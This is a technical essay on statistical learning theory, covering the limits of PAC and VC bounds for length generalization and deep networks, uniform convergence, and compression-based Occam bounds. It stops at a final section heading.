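*Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (Pérez-Guijarro, 2025) proves that the test distribution is not always the best one to train on for learners with limited computing time, provided that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Much of cryptography depends on such functions, and most researchers believe that they exist, although nobody has proved it.

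Pérez-Guijarro's construction starts with a family of functions, each with its own secret key of n bits. Anyone who has the key can compute the function quickly. Without the key, no efficient algorithm that sees examples at random inputs can predict further outputs noticeably better than chance. One-way functions make it possible to build such a family. He then changes each function at just n of its 2^n inputs, so that the outputs there spell out the key, one bit per input.

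Suppose the test distribution is uniform over all inputs and n is 100. A learner that trains on the same distribution will practically never see one of the 100 special inputs, since their total probability is about 8 × 10^(−29). It sees only answers that look random and learns nothing useful. A learner that trains only on the 100 special inputs needs about 519 random examples, on average, to see them all. It then knows the key and can compute the function on every input.

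This is consistent with the PAC theorem, which bounds the number of examples needed, not the computing time. The family has at most 2^100 functions, so 7,392 examples from the test distribution are enough to ensure, with 99 percent probability, that any function in the family that fits them all has an error of at most 1 percent. But finding such a function would take an infeasible search through the keys. Pérez-Guijarro says the example relies on a few inputs being far more informative than the rest, and leaves open whether more natural problems have this property.

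The weight ratio in this example is 0 because almost none of the test inputs occur in training. Learning still succeeds because no two functions in the family agree on all the special inputs, so the answers at those inputs determine the answers at all the others. The weight ratio does not reflect this connection because it depends only on the two distributions, not on the hypothesis class.

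## Longer inputs as a change of distribution

In Pérez-Guijarro's example, the answers at 100 special inputs determine the answers everywhere else. Length generalization would have the same kind of guarantee if the answers on short inputs determined the answers on long ones. Whether they do depends on which rules the hypothesis class contains.

### A complete table of short strings

Suppose a learner trains on binary strings (sequences of 0s and 1s) of at most 20 symbols and is then tested on strings of 40. The *support* of a distribution is the set of inputs with positive probability, and the training and test supports have no string in common. The event "the string has 40 symbols" has probability 0 in training and 1 in testing. The weight ratio is therefore 0, and the repaired theorem gives no number of examples that is enough. Wei (2026) draws the same conclusion in *On the Spatiotemporal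 Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* about a network that trains on sequences of up to 16 symbols and then receives one of 100.

Correct labels for every short input do not by themselves determine the labels of longer inputs. There are 2,097,151 binary strings of at most 20 symbols, counting the empty one. If the learner gets the correct label for every one of them, it no longer faces sampling error, and its error on the training distribution can be exactly zero. But there are 2,097,152 strings of length 21, one more than all the shorter strings combined, and the training data include none of them. If the hypothesis class contains every possible rule, all 2^2,097,152 ways of labelling those longer strings fit the training data equally well. Xiao and Liu (2023) prove a more general result in *Conditions for Length Generalization in Learning Reasoning Skills*. Whenever the training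 data leave out part of a finite input space, some function is right on all the training data and wrong on every other input.

For a concrete case, let the true rule be *parity*, which is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. Compare it with a parity rule that has a switch in it:

g(x) = parity(x) if x has at most 20 symbols, and 1 − parity(x) if x is longer.

The two rules agree on the entire table and disagree on every string outside it. This is the grue problem again, with length in place of the date. The switch can also come at length 21, 35 or 1,000, so infinitely many rules of this kind fit the table.

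Limiting the class to short computer programs does not exclude g, since the switch takes one extra line of code. Rules that change at some length are also ordinary in computing. A program that stores whole numbers in the common signed 32-bit format adds any two nine-digit numbers correctly, so tests on five-digit numbers would find no errors. But it gets nearly all sums of two ten-digit numbers wrong, because the largest number it can store is 2,147,483,647.

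The table does determine the labels of longer strings if no two rules in the class agree on all short strings and differ on a longer one. A class that contains parity but none of the switched versions might have this property, but the PAC definition does not require a class to have it.

### Input size in the PAC definition

The definition in *Understanding Machine Learning* uses a single input space, which may contain inputs of every length. Computer scientists usually use a version with input size as an explicit parameter. In *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, Servedio (2025) fixes the input space as the set of strings of exactly n bits, so the number of examples, m(n, ε, δ), depends on n as well as ε and δ, and so does the running time. In *CS 228*, notes from Valiant's Harvard course, Zhang and Wang (2020) define a separate class C_n of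 possible true rules for each n. A single algorithm must learn C_n for every n, in time polynomial in n, 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the true rule. Valiant's original definition has the same structure, with t yes-or-no variables in place of n bits.

In PAC learning, each input size n defines a separate learning problem. The algorithm receives examples of size n and returns a rule for inputs of size n. The definition limits how fast the number of examples and the running time may grow with n, but it does not relate the rule learned for size n to the rule learned for size n + 1.

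One example is the class of *conjunctions*, which are rules such as "feature 2 is present and feature 7 is absent". There are 3^n of them on n features, because each feature can be required, forbidden or ignored. With ε = δ = 0.01, the finite-class formula gives 2,658 examples for n = 20 and 4,855 for n = 40. This modest growth is what theorists mean when they call the class efficiently learnable. But all 4,855 examples must have 40 features, so under the theorem the 2,658 examples with 20 features don't count toward them.

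An even simpler example shows that rules can be learnable at each length but not across all lengths. For each n, let C_n contain just two rules, parity and its opposite. These disagree on every string, so a single labelled example identifies the true one. Yet knowing that the true rule at length 20 is parity gives no information about the rule at length 21. Suppose we combine all the lengths into one class, with a rule for every way of choosing parity or its opposite at each length. If we take one string of each length, the rules in this class label those strings in every possible way. The class therefore has infinite VC dimension, so by Blumer and colleagues' theorem it is not PAC learnable.

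Padding every string with blanks to a length of 40 makes all inputs the same size but doesn't solve the problem. Positions 21 to 40 are always blank in the training data, just as one pixel is always red in the cat-and-dog example, so the weight ratio is still 0.

Much of the theory for modern networks also leaves length fixed. Xiao and Liu note that earlier PAC results on learning to reason step by step either cover only test problems no longer than the training problems or have bounds that depend on the test length. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) similarly notes that most bounds for transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, assume that training and test inputs come from the same distribution, which implies the same distribution of lengths.

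### Training on every length

The training distribution could give every length some probability instead of stopping at length 20. No input would then lie outside its support, and the PAC theorem would apply to strings of any length.

The theorem does apply, but it bounds the average error over lengths, weighted by how often each length occurs. Suppose a string has more than n symbols with probability 0.95^n, which makes the mean length 20. The probability that a string has more than 90 symbols is 0.95^90, or about 0.0099. A rule that is wrong on all of those strings and right on all the others therefore has a true error of about 0.0099, which meets the PAC standard at ε = 0.01.

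Under any distribution, the probabilities of all the lengths add up to 1, so for any ε above 0, the lengths beyond some cut-off have a total probability below ε. The learned rule may be wrong on all of those lengths with its error still below ε. A smaller ε, or a distribution that favours long strings, only moves the cut-off further out.

In practice, a learner would probably reject this particular rule, because a sample of 7,392 strings contains about 73 with more than 90 symbols, and the rule mislabels all of them. But any finite sample has a longest string, and a rule that equals parity up to that length and the opposite of parity beyond it fits all the data. In a sample of 7,392, the longest string has about an even chance of having at most 181 symbols. If the switch comes at 181, the true error is about 0.00009, far below ε. Each thousandfold increase in the number of examples moves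 the switch outward by only about 135 symbols. Xiao and Liu conclude that some shift of this kind is unavoidable however much data the learner has, since a longer problem can always turn up in testing.

The weight ratio puts a price on accuracy at one particular length. Suppose that all test strings have the same length, and that strings of that length are otherwise distributed as in training. The ratio is then the share of training strings that have this length. For a class of 2^100 rules and ε = δ = 0.01:

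| Length of all test strings | Share of training strings with this length | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.9% | 392,000 |
| 40 | 0.68% | 1.1 million |
| 100 | 0.031% | 23.7 million |
| 200 | 0.00018% | 4.0 billion |
| 1,000 | 2.8 × 10^(−22)% | 2.7 × 10^27 |

So for each length, some number of examples is enough, but this argument does not establish a single number that is enough for all lengths.

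*On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization* (2024) requires error of at most ε at every length, which is a stricter target. One of its learners must keep the error low at each training length separately, as if each length were its own distribution. If the hypothesis class has limited complexity and the training sequences are long enough, the error also stays low on longer inputs. The guarantee at unseen lengths comes from the restriction on the class.

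The objection also depends on the training data covering every length. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) distinguishes training distributions that can produce every input from those that can produce infinitely many inputs but not all of them, and proves that generalization can fail for the second kind. For example, suppose that training strings can be arbitrarily long but always have an even number of symbols. A rule that equals parity at even lengths and its opposite at odd lengths then never makes a mistake in training.

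### Using the same weights at every length

Another objection is that a neural network usually applies the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to inputs of any length. The definition with a separate class for each n allows unrelated rules for lengths 20 and 21, but when the weights are shared, training cannot set the rule for each length independently.

A network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each has at most 2^16,000 settings, and each setting fixes its answers on strings of all lengths, so its hypothesis class is finite even though the set of possible inputs is infinite. There are 2^20,000 ways to choose between parity and its opposite at each length from 1 to 20,000, so the network cannot represent most of them.

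Any two different rules disagree on some string, and a finite class has only finitely many pairs of rules, so there is a length N by which every pair has disagreed at least once. The correct answers for all strings up to length N would therefore determine the answers at every length. But N may be much larger than 20, and the engineers may not know what it is. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that for one idealized type of transformer with two or more layers, no algorithm can compute a sufficient length from the size of the rule. If the transformer's internal numbers have a fixed precision, a sufficient length is computable, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the rule.

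Sharing weights does not exclude the switched rule either. A *recurrent network* reads a string one symbol at a time and applies the same weights at every step. To compute parity, it only has to store whether the number of 1s so far is odd, which takes one bit of memory. To compute g, it must also count symbols until it passes 20. That takes 43 distinct memory states, which fit in six bits. Any recurrent network large enough to hold this counter can represent both rules with shared weights, and both rules match the complete table up to length 20.

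The objection's premise is not quite true for some networks. Many early transformers learned a separate vector for each position in the input. If no training string has more than 20 symbols, the data contain no information about what the vector for position 21 should be.

There may still be good reasons to expect a learner to choose the one-bit rule over the six-bit one. But a proof that relied on this would have to state the learner's inductive bias as an assumption and show that this bias favours the true rule.

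### Length, depth, composition and difficulty

Longer inputs usually differ from shorter ones in more than length. Ten-digit sums, for example, tend to involve more carries and longer runs of carries than five-digit sums. A model that fails on ten-digit sums may be failing because of the number of digits, the number of carries, or the length of the runs, and the theory treats these causes differently.

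*Depth* is the number of reasoning steps that must happen one after another. The expressions (1+2)+(3+4) and ((1+2)+3)+4 both have 11 symbols and need three additions. In the first, the two bracketed sums don't depend on each other, so the depth is two. In the second, each addition needs the result of the one before, so the depth is three. With eight numbers, the same two arrangements have depths of three and seven. Xiao and Liu represent such calculations as graphs, with arrows from each step to the steps that use its result. A model trained on balanced expressions and then given chains of the same length must carry out more consecutive steps. Length can also increase without depth, since checking whether a string starts with a 1 takes one step at any length. Greater depth leads to more errors even when a model has nearly the right method. If each step is right 99.9 percent of the time,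 independently of the others, a chain of ten steps is entirely right 99 percent of the time, but a chain of 1,000 steps only 37 percent of the time.

*Compositional generalization* is accuracy on new combinations of familiar parts. Suppose the engineers' training sums contain plenty of 7s and 8s, but never a 7 directly above an 8. The sum 47 + 28 is then a new combination, even though it is shorter than most of the training examples. The weight ratio for such sums is 0, as it is for longer inputs, but here the engineers can fix the problem by collecting more varied data, because there are only 100 pairs of digits to cover. Xiao and Liu treat this as the main difference between unseen combinations and unseen lengths, since no finite set of examples covers every length.

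Inputs of the same length can vary in difficulty even when they all belong to the training distribution. In 77,777 + 22,225, the units produce a carry and every other column adds up to 9, so the carry runs through the whole number. Only 450,000 of the 10 billion pairs in the engineers' training distribution do this, a share of 0.000045, so a rule can get all of them wrong and still easily pass at ε = 0.01. If the test consists only of such sums, the weight ratio is 0.000045, and about 164 million training examples are enough for a class of 2^100 rules. For ten-digit sums the ratio is 0, so the corresponding formula gives no number.

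Testers can separate some of these effects by changing one thing at a time. For example, 1,111,111,111 + 2,222,222,222 is a long sum that requires no carrying, so if a model fails on it, carrying cannot be the reason.

### Missing guarantees and predicted failures

When the training and test distributions differ, the PAC theorem does not imply that the test error will be low or that it will be high. If the target is parity, a learner that trains on strings of up to 20 symbols and happens to return parity is correct at every length, even though the weight ratio is 0.

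Xiao and Liu go further and describe their result about incomplete training data as showing the "impossibility" of perfectly learning a reasoning step. They prove that some function fits the training data and is wrong everywhere else, but the true function also fits the training data. Their proof does not involve a learner, so it does not establish whether a learner would return one of these two functions or something in between.

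Predicting that a learner will fail on longer inputs requires a further assumption, such as that parity and its switched version are equally likely to be the true rule. Every learner would then be wrong, on average, on half of the strings longer than 20 symbols, because any answer that is right under one rule is wrong under the other. Hardly anyone would accept that assumption for an actual task. People who expect a model to extend addition correctly think the ordinary rule is far more probable than one that changes at some arbitrary number of digits, and that the model's design or training leads it to favour the ordinary rule. Both beliefs may be correct, but the theorem doesn't support either of them.

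Some networks do generalize to longer inputs without a PAC guarantee. Wei reports a network that trained on 16-digit addition and then added numbers of up to a million digits without error. The network applies one local rule at every position and repeats it until the state stops changing, so much of the connection between short and long sums is built into the architecture before training. The result is therefore good evidence that this design works for addition, but it tells us little about networks in general.

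Proofs that do cover longer inputs can be just as poor at predicting failure. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) points out that earlier theory gave sample-size bounds for certain idealized transformers that were doubly exponential in the size of the rule, while in experiments transformers often generalized to longer inputs rather quickly. Those bounds limited how much data a learner might need in the worst case. The paper's own theorem applies only when the training strings reach a certain length. Henry and colleagues write that below that length there is "no assurance of length generalization", though a particular transformer may still generalize.

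## Why standard PAC bounds say nothing about deep networks

Even when the test inputs come from the training distribution, so that the PAC theorems apply, the error bound they give for a deep network is vacuous because the hypothesis class is so rich. Aaronson and colleagues name this as one of two ways the theorems of the 1980s fall short of explaining modern deep learning. The other is that the theorems assume a single distribution for training and test inputs.

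### The VC dimension of a network

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. The most common function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each setting of the weights gives one rule, and the hypothesis class is the set of all these rules.

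Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, worked out how rich this class can be. For ReLU networks with W weights and L layers, the largest possible VC dimension d satisfies

c · W · L · log(W/L) ≤ d ≤ C · W · L · log W,

where c and C are constants. Practical networks have far fewer layers than weights, so the two sides differ only by a constant factor. The upper bound holds for every network of that size. The lower bound holds for a specially built one, and an ordinary image network may have a smaller VC dimension.

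The VC dimension can exceed the number of weights because one weight can store many answers. In the lower-bound construction, the first layer selects one of many weights, and the later layers output one of its binary digits. The digits can take any values, so the network can label all combinations of weight and digit position in every possible way. With 48 layers and 25 million weights, the construction can store 117 digits in each of about 23.2 million weights, so the network's VC dimension is at least 2.7 billion.

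ImageNet, a standard collection for training image networks, has about 1.28 million training photographs. Blumer and colleagues' formula requires about 22 trillion examples to guarantee an error of at most 1 percent when the VC dimension is 2.7 billion. The formula guarantees an error below 50 percent with ImageNet's 1.28 million examples only if the VC dimension is at most about 17,000.

Real computers do not store 117 digits in a weight. If each of 25 million weights has 32 bits, there are at most 2^800,000,000 rules, and the finite-class bound applies. Solving it for the error gives

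ε = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/m ≈ 433

for 1.28 million photographs, although no error rate can exceed 1. A guarantee of 1 percent would take about 55 billion photographs.

Any guarantee that depends only on the class and covers every distribution must be weak here, however it is proved. As the first section showed, when a class shatters d points, every learner's error after m training examples, averaged over the possible labellings of those points, is at least (d − m)/(2d). For the specially built network and 1.28 million examples, this lower bound is about 0.4998, and random guessing gives 0.5.

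Skalse points out that adding weights to a network increases the amount of data the theory requires, even though in practice it typically improves performance. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) notes that the VC guarantee applies only when the examples far outnumber the VC dimension.

### Training on random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment that made it much harder to argue that training never reaches most of these rules and that the class that matters is much smaller. They trained standard image networks on correctly labeled photographs, then trained them again on the same photographs with random labels, without changing the training settings. They used ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, and CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training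 images in ten categories.

Their results without *explicit regularization* (techniques such as a penalty on large weights, meant to keep a network from fitting noise) included these:

| Network and data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
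| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Guessing is right 10 percent of the time on CIFAR10 and 0.1 percent of the time on ImageNet, so the networks learned nothing useful about the test labels from the random data. They still fitted the training labels almost as well as before, and training took only a small constant factor longer. Even with two kinds of regularization, Inception V3 fitted 91.18 percent of the random ImageNet labels.

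If a bound on the gap between training error and true error depends only on the hypothesis class and the number of examples, it must have the same value for both CIFAR10 runs. On random labels, the training error was 0 and the true error was 90 percent, so a valid bound must be at least 90 percentage points. The same bound applies to the true labels, where the actual gap was about 14 points. Random guessing also has an error of 90 percent, so the bound is vacuous.

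More refined measures can fail for the same reason. *Rademacher complexity* measures how well, on average, the best rule in the class can match random yes-or-no labels on the training inputs. It takes its largest value, 1, for a class that can fit any labels. *Uniform stability* limits how much replacing one training example can change the learner's predictions. This limit has to hold for all possible labels, so it is the same whether the labels are true or random.

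Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2m + p weights can fit any labels on m distinct inputs of p numbers each. The first layer projects the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide. Each unit then bends the function between two neighbouring points so that it reaches the next label. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images, each with 2,352 numbers after cropping, so 102,352 weights would be enough for such a network. The small Inception network had 1,649,402. The theorem establishes only that suitable weights exist, but the experiment showed that ordinary training finds weights that fit.

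*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that training on random labels can help a network learn real labels afterwards, so such networks learn something about the images themselves.

### Uniform convergence and the rules that training finds

Most of these bounds rest on *uniform convergence*, which the proof for agnostic learning in the first section also used. A class has this property if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, training error and true error are within ε of each other for every rule in the class at once. The random-label experiment rules out a useful bound of this kind for the whole class, but theorists could still apply uniform convergence to the smaller class of rules that training returns when given the true labels.

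Many researchers tried this after 2016, usually by measuring the size of the weights or how far they moved during training. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested two such bounds on a five-layer network that learned to recognize handwritten digits. With m training examples, the test error fell in proportion to m^(−0.43), but the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68 because the weights grew with m. Quadrupling the data therefore cut the error by about 45 percent and multiplied the bounds by at least 2.6. In this experiment, the network trained on one example at a time, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

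Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that in some cases no bound of this kind can work, however small the class is. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) gives a simplified version of the argument. Suppose the inputs are strings of 40 bits, all equally likely, and call two strings opposites if they differ in every bit. An artificial learner returns a rule that is right everywhere except on the opposites of its training inputs. After 1,000 examples, the rule is wrong on at most 1,000 of about 1.1 trillion strings, so its true error is less than one in a billion.

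Suppose we replace every input in a sample S with its opposite, correctly labeled, to get a mirrored sample S′. The rule learned from S gets everything in S′ wrong (ignoring the rare samples that contain two opposite strings), yet S′ is exactly as likely to occur as S. Uniform convergence lets us set aside samples of total probability δ, but every rule learned from a remaining sample must have a small gap between its true error and its error on every remaining sample. To avoid keeping both S and S′, we would have to set aside one of them for every S, and the samples set aside would have a total probability of at least 1/2. For any smaller δ, some rule with a true error near 0 has an error of 1 on a remaining sample, so the best possible bound is close to 1.

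In Nagarajan and Kolter's own construction, the learner is an ordinary one. Each input has a short signal part, which depends on the label y (either +1 or −1), and a long noise part z, which does not:

x = (2yu, z), where u is a fixed vector with squared length 1/m.

The n coordinates of z are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 32/n, so the squared length of z is about 32. A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step for each example, which adds the input to the weights if y is +1 and subtracts it if y is −1. After m examples, the weights are

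w = (2mu, y₁z₁ + … + y_m z_m).

The classifier is right about an input when y times its output is positive. The signal always contributes 4m times the squared length of u, which is 4. The contribution of the noise depends on the input:

| Input | From the signal | From the noise, about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 4 | 0 ± 1 | almost always right |
| Training input | 4 | +32 | right |
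| Training input with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | wrong |

These numbers assume 1,000 noise coordinates per training example, which makes the true error about 4 in 100,000. Training inputs get the extra 32 because the weights contain those inputs' noise. Reversing the noise changes the extra 32 to −32, so the classifier gets every reversed training input wrong. A Gaussian is symmetric, so a sample with all its noise reversed is as likely as the original, and the rest of the argument is the same as for opposite strings. For δ up to 1/4, even the best two-sided bound over the rules that training finds is at least 1 − ε, although each of those rules may have a true error of at most ε.

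Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained ReLU network. The inputs lay on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions with radii of 1 and 1.1, and the network had to tell which sphere a point was on. Its test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified every moved point, even with 60,000 of them. They conjecture that training often finds a boundary that is simple on a large scale, with tiny fluctuations around the training data that rarely affect new inputs.

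### How far the failure reaches

The construction relies on samples where a rule with low true error has high training error. Users need protection only from the opposite case, so the argument would not apply to a one-sided bound, which limits only how far the true error can exceed the training error. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this, but add that existing techniques produce two-sided bounds and are hard to make one-sided. Even PAC-Bayes bounds, which concern a weighted average of many rules and are usually stated in one-sided form, are nearly vacuous in their examples. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), repeats another caveat from the original paper, that uniform convergence might still work for networks trained with explicit regularization.

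*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that uniform convergence can be necessary for learning a class in general and still fail to account for how well one algorithm generalizes on one distribution. This is consistent with the theorem that a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

Negrea and colleagues defend uniform convergence by applying it to a substitute for the learned rule. In the example with opposite strings, the substitute discards the first 20 bits of every training input and redraws them at random each time it classifies an input. It is wrong at the opposite of a training input about once in a million times, so the mirrored samples have little effect. The redrawn inputs have the same distribution as the originals, so on average the substitute has the same true error as the original rule, and a bound on that average applies to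 both. For 1,000 examples, their theorem bounds the expected error at about 0.7 percent, whereas applying uniform convergence directly gives a bound of nearly 100 percent.

The reply works for this example and for a form of linear regression that Negrea and colleagues also analyse. To use it for an image network, someone would have to find a suitable substitute and prove that its error is close to the network's. Nagarajan and Kolter had already noted that their linear classifier has a small bound if one deletes its noise weights, but they do not think such a bound fully explains why the original classifier works. The disagreement is partly about whether a proof that uses uniform convergence for only one step counts as an explanation by uniform convergence.

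*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes a simpler obstacle, which is noisy labels. Suppose that random misprints in the labels make even the best possible rule wrong 5 percent of the time. A network that fits its training data perfectly, misprints included, has a training error of 0 and a true error of at least 5 percent. No valid bound on the gap between the two errors can fall below 5 percentage points, however much data the network receives. An ordinary PAC bound for a fixed class of finite VC dimension, by contrast, shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows.

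### Why no bound can be tight everywhere

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove a result that also covers bounds not based on uniform convergence. They consider formulas that estimate the true error from the training data, the learned rule and the hypothesis class. When the VC dimension d is large and the sample has at most d/2 examples, no such formula gives a close estimate for every learner and every distribution for which some rule in the class is perfect. Any such formula is off by about 1/8 or more for roughly half of all combinations of learner and distribution.

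Suppose that the class shatters d points, that all of them are equally likely, and that the learner has seen m of them and returned a rule h. In one situation, h is the true rule, which the learner happens to favour, and the error is 0. In another, the true labels of the unseen points are random, and h is an arbitrary choice among the rules that fit. Its error is then about half the share of unseen points, which is at least (d − m)/(2d). The formula has the same inputs in both situations, so in one of them it must be wrong about the error by at least (d − m)/(4d). This is 1/8 when m = d/2, and almost 1/4 for 1.28 million examples and a VC dimension of 2.7 billion.

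A formula could do better if it also received a complete description of the learner. For a learner that ignores its data and always returns the same rule, the training error is an excellent estimate of the true error. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that learners that perform well on part of a rich class face a trade-off. One such class contains the rules that pick out some of 40 bits and answer whether the number of 1s among them is odd. There are 2^40 such rules, and any two disagree on exactly half of all 40-bit strings. Each training example either adds no information or rules out half of the remaining candidates, so 39 examples always leave at least two candidates.

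A learner has to favour one of those two candidates. Its error is 0 if that candidate is the true rule and 1/2 if the other one is. The data and the learner are the same in both cases, so any estimate of the error is off by at least 1/4 in one of them. For learners that favour a suitable part of this class, Gastpar and colleagues prove that with fewer examples than bits, every estimate is off by at least 1/4 with probability above 14 percent for some true rule. Such a learner can be accurate, but nobody can certify this from its training data alone.

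The theorems do not imply that a particular bound is loose for a particular network and task. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers may find tightness across all distributions unimportant, or may doubt that the theorems apply to some published bounds. They recommend that anyone proposing a new bound for such large models name the distributions on which it is meant to be tight, or state its assumptions about the learner. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) is a recent example of work on particular learners and uses formal verification to compute bounds for a given algorithm and dataset.

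Testing a network on fresh labelled examples avoids the problem. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error rate on 50,000 new examples, the size of ImageNet's validation set, is within about 0.7 percentage points of the true error with 99 percent probability. This holds for a network of any size, as long as nobody used those examples to choose the network. But the measurement does not explain why the network does well, and like the PAC theorem, it covers only the distribution the examples came from.

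### Enough data but not enough time

All these results concern how much can be learned from the data, while others concern how long it takes to find a good rule. Skalse notes that, under widely held assumptions about cryptography and complexity, learning some classes takes only a modest number of examples but an infeasible amount of computation.

Neural networks of moderate size are such a class in the worst case. A ReLU unit can compute "a and b" for two bits as max(0, a + b − 1), and 1 − a gives "not a". Networks of moderate size can therefore perform any fast computation on bits, including the functions with secret keys in Pérez-Guijarro's construction, before he alters them to reveal the key. An efficient algorithm that could learn every such network from random examples would also learn to predict these functions, which is impossible if one-way functions exist.

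Zhang and colleagues' theorem implies that a two-layer network with 14,884 weights could memorize the 7,392 examples that are statistically enough for 100-bit keys. However, memorizing those examples would not reveal the key.

The VC bounds put no limit on computing time, so this hardness does not explain why they are vacuous. We can also infer little from it about photographs, whose labels presumably do not depend on a secret key. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, networks easily fit the training data with either true or random labels, so ease of fitting cannot distinguish networks that generalize from those that do not.

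### The dispute over what the bounds explain

Skalse argues that VC theory does apply to neural networks, though some people conclude otherwise. Its theorems hold for every learner, and they describe the worst case. A network would need an enormous amount of data to learn some of the true rules it can represent, and one can construct such rules on purpose. He also considers the classical theory adequate when data are so plentiful that the learner's inductive bias no longer matters. He concedes that it does not explain generalization from smaller samples and has very little to offer out of distribution.

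Critics answer that this leaves the observed generalization unexplained, and the numbers support them. The finite-class bound requires about 55 billion photographs, while such networks work well after about a million. But Skalse is right about the worst case. Random labels are an example, because the network can fit them but cannot predict the label of a photograph it has not seen.

Sterkenburg and colleagues agree that the success of deep networks does not refute the classical theorems. A class of limited richness is necessary for a guarantee that covers all distributions, but a learner with a richer class can still succeed on a particular distribution. In their view, deep learning takes away an explanation of why learners generalize. Theorists used to explain generalization by saying that the learner's class is simple, or that the learner gives up some accuracy on the training data in return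 for simplicity. Deep networks often generalize well when neither is true.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the popular explanation that training tends to select simple rules among the many that fit the data. They argue that the classical theorems concern the richness of the whole class. The finite-class guarantee, for example, depends on the number of rules, so it is the same for a thousand complicated rules as for a thousand simple ones. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual rule to good generalization. They also argue, much as Goodman did, that how simple a rule looks depends on the language used to describe it. The rules sin(αx) look very simple, with a single adjustable number α, yet the class has infinite VC dimension.

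Zhang and colleagues had tried one measure of simplicity, the norm (overall length) of a model's weight vector. In linear models with more weights than examples, standard training finds the solution with the smallest norm. On handwritten digits, a method of this kind had a test error of 1.2 percent with a norm of about 220. Preprocessing the images halved the error to 0.6 percent but raised the norm to 390, so a smaller norm did not mean a smaller error.

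Skalse's remedy is to put a probability distribution over the possible true rules and require success only with high probability under that distribution. If the true rule very probably lies in a part of the class with a much smaller VC dimension, and the learner searches only that part, the standard bounds require far fewer examples. Someone would still have to identify that part for real photographs and show that training stays within it.

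## Bounds for deep networks that do say something, and what they assume

Skalse's remedy requires a probability distribution that reflects which true rules are likely. Theorists can also derive a bound from a distribution over rules without assuming it is accurate. If they fix the distribution before seeing the training data, the bound is valid whatever the true rule is, and it is tight when the distribution gives the learned rule a high probability. Most non-vacuous bounds for deep networks work this way. They depend on the description length of the learned rule rather than on the size of the whole class.

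### The description length of a single rule

The finite-class proof gives every rule the same share of the permitted failure probability δ. The *Occam bound*, named after the principle that simpler explanations are preferable, divides δ unequally. Let P be the *prior*, a distribution over the rules in H that does not depend on the training data, and allow each rule h a failure probability of δ·P(h). These allowances add up to at most δ. By the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, the true error of a given rule exceeds its training error by more than t with probability at most e^(−2mt²), where m is the number of independent examples from D. Setting this equal to δ·P(h) and solving for t gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule h in H satisfies

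error_D(h) ≤ (training error of h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

A convenient prior comes from storing each rule h as a file, in a format where no file is the beginning of another. A rule whose file has L bits gets the probability P(h) = 2^(−L). These probabilities add up to at most 1, because a series of coin flips can begin with at most one of the files. The term ln(1/P(h)) is then about 0.693·L.

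Take the earlier image network with 25 million weights, whose uncompressed file has 800 million bits, and ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs. If engineers can compress the trained network, the penalty (the square root in the bound) shrinks as follows for δ = 0.01:

| Size of the network's file | Penalty, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 800 million bits | 1,472 |
| 1 million bits | 52.0 |
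| 100,000 bits | 16.5 |
| 10,000 bits | 5.2 |

A network that compresses to 100,000 bits and misclassifies 20 percent of the training photographs therefore has a true error of at most 36.5 percent, with 99 percent confidence. The penalty is below 100 percentage points only if the compressed file is smaller than about 3.7 million bits, or one bit for every seven weights. Compression this severe changes the network's predictions and usually raises its training error, so getting the lowest bound means balancing training error against the penalty. The bound applies only to the compressed network.

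This bound can still be informative for networks trained on true labels, even though Zhang and colleagues showed that networks of the same class can fit random labels. Nearly every random assignment of 1,000 categories to 1.28 million photographs takes about 12.8 million bits to describe. A network that fits one perfectly cannot have a much shorter file, so its penalty exceeds 100 points. A network that fits the true labels may have a short file, and so a smaller penalty.

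Sterkenburg and colleagues could not find a theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual rule to good generalization. The Occam bound is not such a theorem, because its proof works for any prior. A file format that reserved its shortest files for a thousand contrived rules would give those rules the same small penalty. The informative part is the observation that networks trained on real data have fairly short files in formats that people chose in advance.

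### Averaging over many settings of the weights

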